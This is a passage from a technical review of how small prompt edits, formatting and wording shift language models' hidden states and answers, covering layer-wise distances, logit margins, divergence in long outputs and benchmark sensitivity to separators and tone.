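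Cheng and Kriegeskorte used the last token of the prompt instead. For any one model, their text prompts all end with the same tokens, whatever the instruction, so the last token's states start out almost identical and separate as attention brings in information from the instruction. The states at the colon in the two Spain prompts also start out almost identical, so the gap there has to grow at first, even in a model that later treats the prompts alike.

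Scott and colleagues report measuring at the ambiguous word itself, but they don't discuss that the causal mask prevents the state at that word from depending on later words. In "The bank of the river was muddy", the only context available at "bank" is "The". In another of their pairs, "I need a pen for writing" and "I need a pen for pigs", everything up to "pen" is identical, so the two states at "pen" must be identical in every layer.

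Yet this pair passed a screen that required clearly different next-token predictions in all three models. Either the screen used a later position or there was a mistake. In many other pairs, the distinguishing context does come before the ambiguous word, as in "The grizzly bear". But the reported distances partly reflect whatever words come before it.

As a control, Scott and colleagues compared representations of the same word across sentences such as "The cat chased the mouse" and "The mouse chased the cat". In Llama-3.2-3B, the median cosine distances were 0.11, 0.22 and 0.19 in the early, middle and late layers, less than half of those for the ambiguous words. Different preceding words therefore don't account for all of the distance for ambiguous words, though the control can't separate the effect of a word's sense from that of the sentence's topic.

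### Equivalent prompts against unrelated ones

However distance is measured, the distance between two prompts needs to be compared with other distances in the same layer. Suppose two wordings of a question are 2 apart in an early layer and 70 apart in the last, while two unrelated questions are 4 apart in the early layer and 280 apart in the last. The wordings end up 35 times as far apart, but their distance falls from a half to a quarter of the distance between the unrelated questions. A classifier could therefore group the wordings together more easily using the last layer than the early one.

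Liu and Chu don't report such a baseline, although they could get one by comparing different questions in the same template. Unrelated prompts may well move apart too. In the collision search by Nikolaou and colleagues, which used mostly unrelated texts, the smallest distances also grew with depth.

The similarity that Li and colleagues found between versions of a program in the middle layers needs a baseline. Scott and colleagues cite earlier work in which arbitrary tokens in decoder-only models were most alike in those layers, so some of the similarity may be what any two tokens would show. The middle layers don't make every pair similar, however, since two of the spacing rules left the states far apart even there.

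Cheng and Kriegeskorte come closest to providing the missing comparison. The gap between prompts grew with depth for every kind of pair they tested, and its size roughly followed how different the tasks were. It was largest when a question about the text replaced an irrelevant one, such as "What is the capital of France?", and smallest for pairs such as "Does this text express joy?" and "Does this text express sadness?"

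They also tested paraphrases, using a method they developed to break down the effect of an instruction. It looks for a single rule that turns the states under instruction A into the states under instruction B for every text. The simplest rule adds the same vector to all the states, and this explained the largest share of the change. More complex rules also rotate, stretch or mix the entries. To check that the rules capture something the model uses, they applied them inside the model. LLaVA-OneVision, a model that takes images as well as text, had answered "yes" when asked whether a picture contained people. Adding the vector for "How many people are in this image?" changed the answer to "two".

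For the paraphrase test, they fitted the rule to a reworded version of instruction B and checked how well it predicted the states under the original wording. The score is

1 − (squared error of the prediction) / (squared distance between the states under A and B)

so it measures error relative to a real change of task. In Llama3-8B-Instruct, rules fitted to three paraphrases did almost as well as one fitted to the original wording, except in the earliest layers. In LLaVA-OneVision, they caught up mainly in the deeper layers. Relative to a change of task, then, a change of wording seems to matter less as depth increases. This is evidence for the kind of gathering that Liu and Chu say is missing, although it comes from only two models with one instruction each.

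The common vector is another possible explanation for the distance of 70. If a template adds the same vector to the state of every question, equivalent prompts in different templates can be far apart while the questions keep their positions relative to one another. Such a shift might have no effect on later layers, or it might affect them, as it did in LLaVA-OneVision. We can't tell which from the distance alone.

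### What remains of the disagreement

The studies differ in almost every choice that affects the result:

| Study | What differs within a pair | Position compared | Measure | Gap with increasing depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and Chu | Template or small edit | End of the prompt | Euclidean distance | Grows |
| Li and colleagues | Spacing or names in code | Last changed token | Cosine similarity | Shrinks, then grows at the end |
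| Cheng and Kriegeskorte | Instruction | End of the prompt | Squared distance over squared length | Grows |
| Scott and colleagues | Sense of a word | The ambiguous word, as reported | Cosine distance | Grows, then partly shrinks |

Only the code comparison by Li and colleagues and the paraphrase test by Cheng and Kriegeskorte concern equivalent requests and account for vector length or the size of a real change of task. Both suggest that models bring equivalent inputs closer together after the early layers. Liu and Chu found that distance grows, but this doesn't contradict the other two results, because longer vectors could produce the same growth.

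It is less clear whether the gap grows or shrinks at the very end. Versions of a program became less similar in the last layer of Qwen2.5-Coder-32B. Scott and colleagues found that the distance between the two uses of a word declined through the late layers of Qwen2.5-32B, then rose sharply in the final layer. Llama-3.2-3B showed no such rise. In the image classifier, pictures of the same class moved apart again in the fourth stage.

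One plausible reason the gap grows in the later layers is that the final state has to specify the next token. If a program has a space before every closing bracket, the model should predict another space before the next bracket. An equivalent program without those spaces can require a different prediction, so states that were similar in the middle layers have to separate before the output.

A small gap in direction doesn't guarantee similar predictions, because probabilities depend on the length of the states as well as their direction. For example, two final states of length 70 with a cosine similarity of 0.995 are 7 apart. If that difference lies along the direction that separates two candidate answers, it can shift the gap between the answers' logits by 7 and the ratio of their probabilities by a factor of about 1,100. In all three models that Scott and colleagues tested, the predictions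 for the two uses of a word differed most in the late layers, where the states had partly converged again. They had selected pairs with different predictions, so some divergence by the end was certain.

Li and colleagues' results show the same thing in practice. Most rewritten programs had similar states in the middle layers of Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, yet rewriting changed whether the model's answer was correct in about 6% of affected cases. Adding a space after a dot, as in the "factorial" example, was among the most disruptive rules across the nine models, although it wasn't one of the two rules that kept the states apart.

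Those two rules turn "()" into "( )" and put a space between a closing bracket and the dot after it. Of the rules for which Li and colleagues counted examples on GitHub, these two produce the rarest code, and their spaced forms appear less than 0.2% as often as the usual ones. A model may learn to represent two spellings similarly only if it has seen both often enough. If so, whether the gap shrinks depends partly on how common the edit is in the training data, and an average over many kinds of edit would hide this.

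## When does an internal difference change the answer?

Whether an internal difference changes the answer depends on the size of the difference, whether later layers process the two states similarly, how close the top two answers are in probability, and how many tokens the model has to generate.

### Stable regions

In *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024) tested what happens when a hidden state moves gradually from one prompt's value to another's. They recorded the state at the last position after the first layer, A for one prompt and B for the other, and built 50 evenly spaced states on the line between them:

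A + α(B − A), with α running from 0 to 1

They then ran the first prompt once for each of these states, replacing the last position's state after the first layer with that state and letting the remaining layers run as usual. For each run they calculated d(α), the Euclidean distance between the resulting final state and the one from the unmodified run, and plotted d(α)/d(1), which starts at 0 and ends at 1.

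The shape of the curve depended on the pair of prompts. For "She opened the dusty book and a cloud of mist" and the same words ending in "dust", the curve for Qwen2-0.5B was close to a straight line. For "The house at the end of the street was very" and the same words ending in "was in", the curve was flat at first, jumped, and then was flat again, so nearly all the change in the output came in one short stretch as the state moved from "very" to "in".

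Janiak and colleagues call the flat parts stable regions, where small movements barely change the output. They conclude that "very" and "in" lie in different regions, with a boundary at the jump, and that "mist" and "dust" probably lie in the same region. Across 1,000 pairs of unrelated excerpts from English books, the jumps were sharper in larger models. Untrained models gave nearly straight lines, and the jumps sharpened during training, so models learn these regions.

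The straight line for "mist" and "dust" is weaker evidence than the jump. Dividing by d(1) makes every curve end at 1, whether the final states are 2 apart or 200, so a straight line shows that the output changes steadily but doesn't show that the change is small. The contrast between similar and dissimilar pairs rests on three hand-picked examples of each, and it was smaller in the larger Qwen2 models. Janiak and colleagues suspect that more capable models make more precise predictions even for very similar prompts.

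They cite a larger comparison as evidence that the regions correspond to meaning, but the result may come from shared last tokens instead. Among the pairs of book excerpts, those with the gentlest curves always shared their last token, and those with the steepest never did. One of the gentle pairs is "And when the" and "a year since, how much I am in the", which have little in common except "the". After only one layer, the state at "the" still consists largely of that word's embedding, so the two states are probably close regardless of what the excerpts mean.

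This makes the result hard to apply to the Spain prompts, which both end in a colon. If researchers moved the colon's state after the first layer, the full stop's position would remain unchanged, and later layers would still draw on it. The hand-picked pairs avoid this problem because only their last tokens differ. The experiment therefore gives little direct evidence about edits in the middle of a prompt.

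### How layers sharpen a boundary

Later work traced the flat stretches to the feed-forward parts of the model. In *Activation plateaus*, Shinkle and Heimersheim (2025) repeated the interpolation in GPT-2 Large and recorded the states after every layer. The flat stretches got flatter and the jump got steeper with each layer. When they fixed the feed-forward output at its average over the whole interpolation, the flat stretches disappeared. Doing the same to the attention output had little effect.

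A toy layer shows what this does to small differences. Let x be a state's position on the line from A to B, and let each layer replace x with

x² / (x² + (1 − x)²)

This leaves 0, ½ and 1 where they are and pushes every other value away from ½. Two pairs of states that start equally far apart then end up very differently:

| States | Gap at the start | After 1 layer | After 2 layers | After 3 layers |
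|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 and 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.047 | 0.004 | 0.00002 |
| 0.45 and 0.55 | 0.10 | 0.198 | 0.381 | 0.666 |

Three layers almost erase the gap in the first pair, which lies well inside one region. They make the gap in the second pair, which straddles the boundary, more than six times as large. If real layers behave like this, an average over many edits can hide both outcomes, and an edit in the same place can be harmless in one prompt but not in another.

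The direction of the movement matters as well as its size. In *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) rotated hidden states in an early layer and measured the angle at which the state near the top of the model began to change substantially. They took some directions from pairs such as "He ran home" and "She ran home", and others from contrasts in sentiment, language or register. When they rotated along an even mixture of two such directions, this change began at a larger angle than expected if only the size of the movement mattered. Mixtures of random directions showed almost no such effect.

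The preference is modest, but it held in all six models tested. The fitted exponent p was typically about 2.3, where 2 means no preference. For two equally sensitive directions, a mixture has to go 2^(1/2 − 1/p) times as far as either direction alone to have the same effect, or about 5% further at p = 2.3. The result fits the idea that a full stop matters mainly when it shifts something the model tracks, such as formality, although the study included no punctuation edits.

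The six models included Gemma-2-9B. Janiak and colleagues had called Gemma a notable exception to their results without giving details, so the exception may apply only to some versions of Gemma or to their way of measuring.

In *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins* (2026), Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues at the interpretability company Goodfire moved states along circles instead of straight lines in models from the Llama 3, OLMo 3 and Qwen 3 families. They found that two states taken from real text had a barrier between them, a zone that the next few layers stretch apart. Artificial states with similar statistics usually had no such barrier.

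Crossing such a barrier can change what a model does. When the researchers asked Llama 3 8B Instruct "Why is the sky blue?" and pushed the state at the first token of its reply into the region typical of refusals, the model refused to answer. But they pushed the state deliberately, and farther than a stray comma would be expected to move it. Finlayson and colleagues chose their pairs of states at random from web pages and other documents. They expect a more complicated picture for very similar states, such as those of the same token in slightly different contexts, and the two colons in the Spain prompts fit that description.

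### The margin

A model can change its answer without crossing a boundary, if two answers are almost tied. The margin is the gap between the logits of the two highest-scoring answers. If only two answers are in contention and the leader has margin m, the softmax gives it the probability

P(leader) = 1 / (1 + e^(−m))

Suppose the margin is 0.05, so the leader has a probability of 51%. An edit that shifts the margin by 0.10 against the leader turns it into −0.05. The old leader now has 49%, and greedy decoding picks the other answer. With a margin of 3, the same shift takes the leader from 95.3% to 94.8%, and nobody reading the answers would notice. (If the system samples instead, the first edit changes the share of each answer by about two and a half percentage points and there is no sudden flip.)

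Crossing a boundary also doesn't guarantee a new answer, because the same answer can have the highest logit on both sides. In the invented logits for the Spain prompts, the full stop cut Madrid's lead over "The" from 2.0 to 1.3, but "Madrid" still had the highest logit. That shift is seven times the size of the one that flips the near-tie.

An edit flips the answer only if its push is at least as large as the lead, so the number of flips alone doesn't measure how strongly the edit acts on a model. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) points out that, when suggestions pull models away from their original answers, one model may flip less often only because it started with larger leads. The study sorts questions into five groups by their initial lead and compares suggestions within each group. Comparisons of prompt sensitivity between models would benefit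 from the same correction, especially when one model is much better at the task.

### Does the margin predict which answers flip?

The best-known evidence that confident answers stay the same when a prompt is reworded comes from *ProSA* (Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2024). The researchers put each question from CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, into 12 templates and gave them to three models with 7 to 20 billion parameters. They measured a model's confidence on each question as the probability of the most likely token, averaged over the 12 templates. In all three models, confidence was highest on the questions where rewording made the least difference to correctness.

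Zhuo and colleagues' data aren't enough to establish their conclusion that sensitivity is essentially a reflection of confidence. They measured both on the same 12 prompts, so a template that confuses the model can lower confidence and raise sensitivity at the same time. Their sensitivity score also counts only changes between right and wrong, so a model that switches from one wrong option to another is scored as stable.

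The margin depends on both the model's confidence in its top candidate and how the remaining probability is divided among the rivals. If the top candidate has 60% and a single rival has 40%, the margin is ln(0.6/0.4) = 0.41. If four rivals have 10% each instead, the margin is ln(0.6/0.1) = 1.79, and it takes a shift more than four times as large to change the top candidate.

A newer test measures the margin only on the original question. Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Many Perturbations, Shared Failure Dynamics*, took 500 MMLU questions, each with six published rewrites, and kept for each model the questions whose original version it answered correctly. Qwen3-32B then answered 193 of 2,394 rewrites incorrectly (8%), and Gemma 4 31B answered 185 of 2,568 incorrectly (7%). Some rewrites do more than rephrase, for example by adding a red herring, and the researchers don't assume that every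 rewrite preserves the task.

Each predictor's score is its AUROC, the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen failure as riskier than a randomly chosen success. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect predictor scores 1. For Qwen, the original margin alone scored 0.869. A first-order estimate of the kind behind Liu and Chu's bound scored only 0.683, even though it includes the margin and uses the rewritten prompt's hidden state.

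Adding two more numbers raised the score to 0.953: the distance between the original and rewritten states at a late layer, and how much that distance grew or shrank over the next few layers. The same three numbers gave 0.910 for Gemma. Both additions require running the rewritten prompt, so they help explain failures, but only the margin can be used to predict them before anyone rewords the prompt. The researchers also picked the best layers using the same set of questions, which probably inflated the higher scores.

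Hu and colleagues also ran the random-direction control that Liu and Chu's patching experiment lacked. They used logic questions that Qwen answered correctly before a rewrite but incorrectly after it. Adding back what the rewrite had changed in the output of one late attention layer restored the right answer in 16 of 37 cases. Adding random directions of the same length restored it in none of 148 attempts, and adding directions from other questions with the same correct letter restored it in 10 of 148. So the failures depend on a particular direction that differs from question to question.

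Whether a rewrite caused an error also depended on the order of the answer options. Of the 32 rewrites that caused an error, 28 did so in only one of four orders, and none did so in all four. The errors therefore can't be attributed to the rewrites alone. A rewrite and an order that are each harmless can cause an error together, as one would expect if each moves the margin a little.

Some edits shift margins systematically. *When Irrelevant Text Matters* (2026) added irrelevant text to yes/no questions for models that take images as well as text, and found that the new margin was roughly a linear function of the old one:

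new margin ≈ a × old margin + b

If a = 0.8 and b = −1 (invented values) and a positive margin means "yes", every "yes" with an old margin below 1.25 turns into "no", while a "yes" with a margin of 5 falls to 3 and stays "yes". The measured flip rates were also highest for questions with small margins and fell as the margins grew.

However, a large margin doesn't guarantee that the answer will stay the same when the question is reworded. *Mechanistically Guided LoRA Improves Paraphrase Consistency in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes a model that was asked about the same chest X-ray in two ways. When the question was "Is there pleural effusion?", the margin for "yes" was 8.75, which is a probability of 99.98% if "yes" and "no" are the only options. When it was "Is pleural fluid present?", the margin fell to −0.625, or 35%, and the answer changed to "no". The researchers took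 this case from a collection of flips, so it doesn't show how often such shifts happen. But a hospital that checked for flips by rewording only the questions with narrow margins would have missed this one.

### Long answers

Everything so far concerns a single token. A chat model may write hundreds or thousands of tokens, and the edit has another chance to change the output at each one.

Suppose that an edit has an independent 1% chance of changing each of 200 tokens. The probability that at least one changes is

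1 − 0.99²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.87

The probability of a change would be 10% for an answer of ten tokens and over 99.99% for one of 1,000 tokens. In practice the risk varies between tokens, because some are far more likely than any alternative and others are nearly tied with one, but this variation can have little effect on the overall probability. If 190 of the 200 tokens can't change and the other ten each have a 20% chance of changing, the probability is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or 89%.

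The first output token that differs matters most, because every later token depends on it. If a proof that √2 is irrational opens with "Suppose" after one prompt and "Assume" after the other, the texts the model is continuing now differ in that word as well as in the original edit, and each new difference can lead to more.

The clearest measurements of this process keep the prompt fixed and change only how the computer rounds its numbers, which can be enough to alter the output. Rounding errors are a useful stand-in for a very small edit because they change the logits slightly and carry no meaning.

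Du, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant*, ran the same prompts through the same models in two 16-bit number formats, bf16 and fp16. Across six models and three benchmarks, between 49% and 100% of the outputs differed. With TinyLlama, a 1.1-billion-parameter model, 59 of 100 answers to school maths problems from the GSM8K benchmark diverged. At the step where they diverged, the median margin between the top two tokens was about 0.00001, and in 30 cases the two were exactly tied. In answers that stayed the same, the median margin at the comparison step was 5.9. Of the 59 diverging pairs, 24 also differed in length, one of them by 236 tokens.

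*Vega-Fafnir* (2026) shows how such splits build up over the length of an answer by comparing processing one token at a time with processing four at once. The two methods should give identical results, but they round differently. By token 64, 32% of the outputs had diverged. If the risk were constant and independent for each token, it would be 0.6% per token, and 54% of the outputs would have diverged by token 128. The actual figure was 60%, which is fairly close.

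How large the risk per token is depends on how common close calls are. *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models* (2026) derives a formula for small random disturbances:

share of tokens that flip ≈ ρ × σ / √π

Here σ is the typical size of the disturbance to each logit, and ρ is the density of margins near zero. In *Vega-Fafnir*, 5.6% of the positions in GSM8K answers had a margin of at most 0.25. If margins are spread evenly over that range, ρ is 0.056 / 0.25 = 0.22 per logit, and a disturbance of 0.08 logits is enough to flip 1% of tokens. On two sets of school science questions, nearly twice as many positions had margins that small, so the same disturbance would flip nearly 2%. The formula assumes that the disturbance is unrelated to the margin. This is reasonable for rounding but less so for a change of wording, so the formula is only a rough guide for edited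 prompts.

### Different text, same answer

Most of these splits don't matter to the user. For example, the replies "Madrid" and "The capital of Spain is Madrid" start with different tokens but give the same answer. A proof that starts with "Assume" can follow the same steps as one that starts with "Suppose".

Du and colleagues found that on HumanEval, a set of programming problems, Qwen2.5-3B wrote identical text in both number formats only 26% of the time, but the two programs either both passed or both failed the tests 98% of the time. Qwen solves about half of the problems. TinyLlama wrote identical text 32% of the time and its test results always matched, but that is less impressive if a model this small fails nearly every problem in both formats.

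Results were worse on maths problems, with 19% of Qwen2.5-3B's GSM8K answers changing between right and wrong. Du and colleagues prompted the model without the chat format it was trained on, which may have made it less reliable than in normal use.

One way to think about these results is to treat the text after a split as a fresh attempt at the problem. If the model solves a given problem in a fraction q of its attempts, two independent attempts disagree on correctness with probability

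2 × q × (1 − q)

For q = 0.5 this is 50%, for q = 0.9 it is 18%, and for q = 0.99 it is 2%. It depends on q for each problem, not on the average over the benchmark. Qwen solved about half of the programming problems, yet its results almost never changed, so it must have solved some problems nearly every time and failed others nearly every time. A small edit is most likely to change the final answer on problems that a model solves only some of the time.

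Long answers usually have small margins, so it is hard to tell which of the two makes an answer change. *Exact on Paper* (2026) studied ways to speed up a model that change its calculations only through rounding. It measured each output's margin at the 10th percentile of its tokens, and the tenth of questions with the smallest margins accounted for 70% of the changed answers. This measure predicted which answers would change with an AUROC of 0.89. Output length alone reached 0.88, because longer outputs also had smaller margins. Choosing the longest answers to double-check would therefore work almost as well as choosing those with the smallest margins.

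Changing the margins by training is a better test of whether they matter. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) added a penalty during fine-tuning whenever the margin between the top two tokens was small. On GSM8K, this cut flipped tokens by 35% and the share of outputs that diverged from 54% to 38%, so wider margins do make outputs more stable. However, accuracy also fell by 1.3 to 2.9 points, with larger drops when the enforced margin was larger.

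Reasoning models, which write out a long chain of steps before they answer, should be especially prone to such splits. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) found that these models' top two tokens often have nearly equal probabilities, and that their results vary more under rounding errors than those of other models. This suggests that a stray comma will often change the text of the reasoning, but the final answer may change less often. If a reasoning model solves a problem in 99% of its attempts, by the formula above, two completely different chains of steps would differ in correctness only about 2% of the time.

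## How far do formatting and wording move results, and do the shifts follow a pattern?

When two candidate answers are nearly tied, a tiny edit to the prompt can change which one the model gives. Across a test, changes from wrong to right often don't balance those from right to wrong, so the model's average score moves, sometimes by tens of percentage points.

### Equivalent layouts of the same task

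Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, measured these shifts with a grammar, a set of rules that generates equivalent layouts of a prompt. A layout consists of fields such as "Passage" and "Answer", each with a label, a separator and a slot for text. The grammar can change the separator (a colon, two colons, a dash, a line break), the capitalization of the labels, the spacing between fields and the numbering of options, but not the wording or order of the labels. The researchers chose separators and spacings that people typically use in prompts.

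They tested 53 tasks in which the model picks from a fixed set of answers. Each prompt contained one or five worked examples, always the same ones in the same order. For each task, they chose ten formats at random and calculated the spread, the best accuracy minus the worst. The median spread was 7.5 points across models from the LLaMA-2 and Falcon families, and several tasks had spreads above 70 points.

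In one task, the model reads a short passage and decides whether it concerns a stereotype about gender, profession, race or religion. With the labels "passage:" and "answer:", accuracy was 4.3%. Removing the two colons raised it to 82.6%, though the same edit lowered accuracy under a different scoring rule. Guessing among the four answers would be right about 25% of the time, so a model that scores 4.3% is making systematic errors. It could score that low by giving nearly every passage the same answer, one that is rarely correct.

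Such examples are the most extreme results of a large search. When Sclar and colleagues changed one element of a format at a time, accuracy moved by less than 5 points in 89% of cases (76% under the stricter of their two scoring rules). Across 500 formats, the standard deviation of accuracy was about 4 points for the median task, so an arbitrarily chosen format will usually score within a few points of the average.

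The spread between the best and worst formats also grows with the number of formats tried. If accuracies follow a bell curve, the spread across 320 formats is nearly twice the spread across ten for the same model. With 320 formats instead of ten, the median spread was 17.1 points for LLaMA-2-70B and 6.4 for GPT-3.5, so the 17.1 doesn't show that the 70-billion-parameter model is more sensitive than the smaller ones.

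### Four tests for caprice

A model could be very sensitive to format and still be regular, for example if it always did better with line breaks than with commas. Users could then learn the rule and follow it. A sensitivity deserves to be called capricious only if all of these hold:

- **No transfer.** An edit that helps one model is no more likely than chance to help another.
- **No similarity.** Similar edits don't have similar effects.
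- **No prediction.** Nobody can tell in advance whether an edit will help or hurt.
- **No purpose.** Ignoring the edit would leave the model at least as good at the task.

On transfer, Sclar and colleagues took pairs of formats and checked whether two models agreed on which was better. LLaMA-2-7B agreed with LLaMA-2-13B in 57% of pairs and with Falcon-7B in 56%, where chance is 50%. Falcon-7B agreed with its own instruction-tuned version in only 61%. If accuracies follow a bell curve in both models, then

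agreement = ½ + arcsin(ρ) / π

where ρ is the correlation between the two models' accuracies. Agreement of 57% corresponds to a correlation of about 0.23, and 61% to about 0.34. Many formats have nearly the same accuracy, and their order is close to a coin toss in any model, so the true correlation may be higher. But it is too weak for anyone to choose a format on one model and rely on it in another.

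The choice of format can change which of two models scores higher. When LLaMA-2-13B or LLaMA-2-70B led by at least 2 points in one format, the other led by at least 2 points in a different format 14% of the time.

To test whether accuracy moves steadily in one direction as a format is edited, the researchers built chains of three formats, each differing from the one before by a single edit. Accuracy rose twice or fell twice in 32.4% of chains on multiple-choice tasks and 33.6% on other tasks. Both figures are close to the 33.3% expected by chance, since two of the six possible orders of three different numbers run steadily up or down.

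Even a perfectly regular model would score well below 100% on this test. Suppose each edit adds or subtracts its own fixed number of points, whatever the rest of the format. The second edit would then continue in the direction of the first about half the time, so the model would score about 50%. It would score even lower if some chains changed the same element twice, because only two of the six possible orders of three separators are steady. The observed figures still match chance closely, but the test was less able to detect a pattern than they suggest.

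In individual examples, similar edits also had opposite effects on different tasks. Adding a space after the double colon in "Passage::" and "Answer::" raised accuracy from 7.6% to 63.8% on one task. On another task, removing the space after the double colon in "input::" and "output::" raised accuracy from 41.8% to 61.6%. Capital letters in the labels helped on one task and hurt on another.

The effect of a formatting choice can be predicted in a minority of cases. Sclar and colleagues tested whether one choice for each element of the format gave clearly better results than another, whatever the other elements were. On 22% of tasks, at least two separators had accuracy ranges that overlapped barely or not at all. The same was true of numbering styles on 10% of tasks, and of capitalization on none. So the separator sometimes affects accuracy regardless of the rest of the format, while the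 effect of capitalization depends on the other elements.

### Orderly states, disorderly scores

Inside the model, a change of format has a much more regular effect. Sclar and colleagues recorded LLaMA-2-7B's final-layer state at the end of the prompt for 1,000 questions in each of ten formats, and trained a classifier to identify the format. The classifier was at least 98% accurate on each of the 31 tasks, using 100 numbers derived from the 4,096 in each state.

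The formats were easy to classify because they often end in different tokens. But a format evidently affects the state in a recognizable way whatever the question, and this effect seems to be related to the results. The more easily the classifier could tell a task's formats apart using just two numbers, the more accuracy tended to vary across those formats. The correlation was 0.42 with one example in the prompt and 0.56 with five.

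A regular change inside the model can still have irregular effects on accuracy, because accuracy doesn't keep rising as a state moves in one direction. Suppose that a model answers yes/no questions. When "yes" is right, its logit leads "no" by anything from 0 to 4, spread evenly over the questions. When "no" is right, "no" leads by the same range. Each format then adds a fixed push towards "yes" on every question. With these invented numbers:

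| Push towards "yes" | Right when the answer is "yes" | Right when the answer is "no" | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 50% | 100% | 75% |
| 0 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| +2 | 100% | 50% | 75% |

Moving from the format at −2 to the one at 0 is the same internal change as moving from 0 to +2, but the first move raises accuracy by 25 points and the second lowers it by 25. A classifier could identify all three formats perfectly, even though someone who looked only at the scores would find no pattern.

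In this example, an edit's effect depends on the bias already created by the rest of the prompt. That would explain why the same space can help in one format and hurt in another. Real formats probably also push different questions in different directions, as Hu and colleagues found with reworded questions.

### One character between the examples

Su, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A single character can make or break your LLM evals*, studied a single choice that everyone who puts worked examples in a prompt has to make, which is how to separate them. They tried 30 separators, from the comma to the line break, and left everything else alone. These are the spreads in percentage points:

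| Model | MMLU | ARC Challenge | CommonsenseQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 18.3 | 5.8 | 29.1 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 29.4 | 10.5 | 16.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 23.5 | 1.8 | 5.1 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 16.1 | 2.6 | 40.0 |

According to the abstract, brittleness doesn't improve with scale. The larger Llama's spread is smaller than the 8-billion-parameter model's on two of the three benchmarks and larger on the third, so the results don't support a trend in either direction.

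A large spread can come from a single separator. Gemma scored between 79.0% and 81.4% on CommonsenseQA with 29 of the 30 separators, but only 65.0% with the question mark. GPT-4o had the largest spread on MMLU, 45.6 points, although the researchers had to score it differently. It scored between 65% and 79% with 27 of the separators, but only 33% with the question mark.

Su and colleagues also say that changing the separator can put any model in the lead. In their full MMLU results for the three smaller models, however, Llama can lead only if its rivals use a different separator. When all three use the same one, Qwen leads with 25 of the 30 separators, Gemma with five and Llama with none.

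The ranking of separators carries over between models somewhat better than the ranking of Sclar's formats. Across all 435 pairs of the 30 characters, Gemma and Llama-70B agree on which character gives the higher MMLU score 75% of the time, the two Llamas 63%, and Qwen and Llama-70B 49%, which is about chance. The exclamation mark ranked first or second in all four open models, and the question mark ranked last or second to last in three of them.

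One possible reason is that the separator comes right after each example's answer, so the prompt contains strings such as "Answer: B?" or "Answer: B!". A question mark there can look like doubt about the answer, and an exclamation mark like emphasis. Su and colleagues didn't test this explanation, and GPT-4o's results count against it, since the exclamation mark was its third-worst separator.

Similar characters also have similar effects within some of the models. The 30 separators include three pairs of brackets. This table shows how many points higher each model scored on MMLU with the opening bracket than with the closing one:

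| Brackets | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-2-9B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Round | −3.4 | 6.6 | 6.1 | 9.5 |
| Square | −4.2 | 8.7 | 6.6 | 4.8 |
| Curly | −6.4 | 9.9 | 3.8 | −3.1 |

Gemma and Qwen did better with all three opening brackets, and Llama-8B did better with all three closing ones. Three pairs is a small sample, but we would expect this pattern if each model had learned something about brackets in general and what it learned varied by model.

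Training data may explain why the line break does well. Su and colleagues counted five separator characters in a public set of instruction-tuning data, and the line break was by far the most frequent, at 67%. Frequency doesn't explain much else. The semicolon was the rarest, at under 1%, yet Llama-70B scored higher with it than with the vertical bar, which made up 16% of the count.

### What the separator does to attention, and what helps

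Su and colleagues tested how separators affect a model by having it look up one key in a small dictionary in the prompt. Llama-8B's accuracy ranged from 0% to 95% depending on the separator. Replacing spaces with line breaks raised the right key's score relative to the other keys by 25%. They conclude that a good separator steers attention to the relevant part of the prompt.

They call this an attention score, but they compute it with feature ablation, which removes parts of the input and measures how much the output changes. The score shows which parts the output depends on, not how much weight the attention heads give them. The output has to depend on the right key for the model to look it up correctly, so a higher score partly reflects more correct answers. The result fits their explanation, but it would fit others too.

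They also tried two remedies, one of which was to add a line at the top of the prompt naming the separator. This raised average accuracy for all three models on all three benchmarks, by 1.5 to 27.9 points. In their full results, the spread in accuracy between separators shrank in five of the nine cases and grew in four, although they describe the change as a gain in robustness. For Llama-8B on CommonsenseQA, the spread grew from 29 points to 46, because some separators gained far more from the extra line than others. The line is still worth adding for the higher average accuracy.

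The other remedy was to fine-tune a 3-billion-parameter Llama on data with randomly chosen separators, which they report as a failure. However, the same model fine-tuned with ordinary separators had an MMLU spread of only 1.2 points, compared with 2.2 with random separators, so there was almost no room for improvement. Either this model was never very sensitive or ordinary fine-tuning had already solved most of the problem. The second possibility deserves a proper test.

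If formats mostly bias a model towards particular answers, as in the yes/no example, another remedy is to measure that bias and subtract it. Su and colleagues cite a 2021 study in which this kind of calibration partly removed shifts of up to 30%.

### "Please" and "I order you"

Rewording a prompt can alter its tone without changing its layout. In *Prompting Science Report 1*, Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4o 198 graduate-level science questions, each 100 times, beginning with either "Please answer the following question" or "I order you to answer the following question". They set the temperature to 0, which should result in greedy decoding.

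On single questions, changing the wording shifted the share of right answers by up to 61 percentage points in one direction and 63 in the other. Chance can't explain shifts this large. With 100 attempts per wording, the standard error of a difference is at most 7 points, so if wording had no effect, the largest of the 198 differences should be only about 20 points.

Yet the effects almost cancel. In the report, the ten largest differences in one direction add up to 315 points and the ten largest in the other to 399. The remaining 84 points, spread over 198 questions, move the average by 0.4 points, so someone who compared only the averages would conclude that the phrase has no effect.

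The small differences that remain don't transfer between models either. When a question counted as correct if the model answered it correctly in most of its attempts, GPT-4o scored slightly higher when ordered, while the smaller GPT-4o-mini scored slightly higher when asked politely. Only the GPT-4o-mini result was statistically significant, and it was one of many comparisons.

The same group later tested threats and offers of money in *I'll pay you or I'll kill you — but will you care?* (2025). They report no meaningful effect on average but large swings on individual questions, and no reliable way to predict which questions would benefit.

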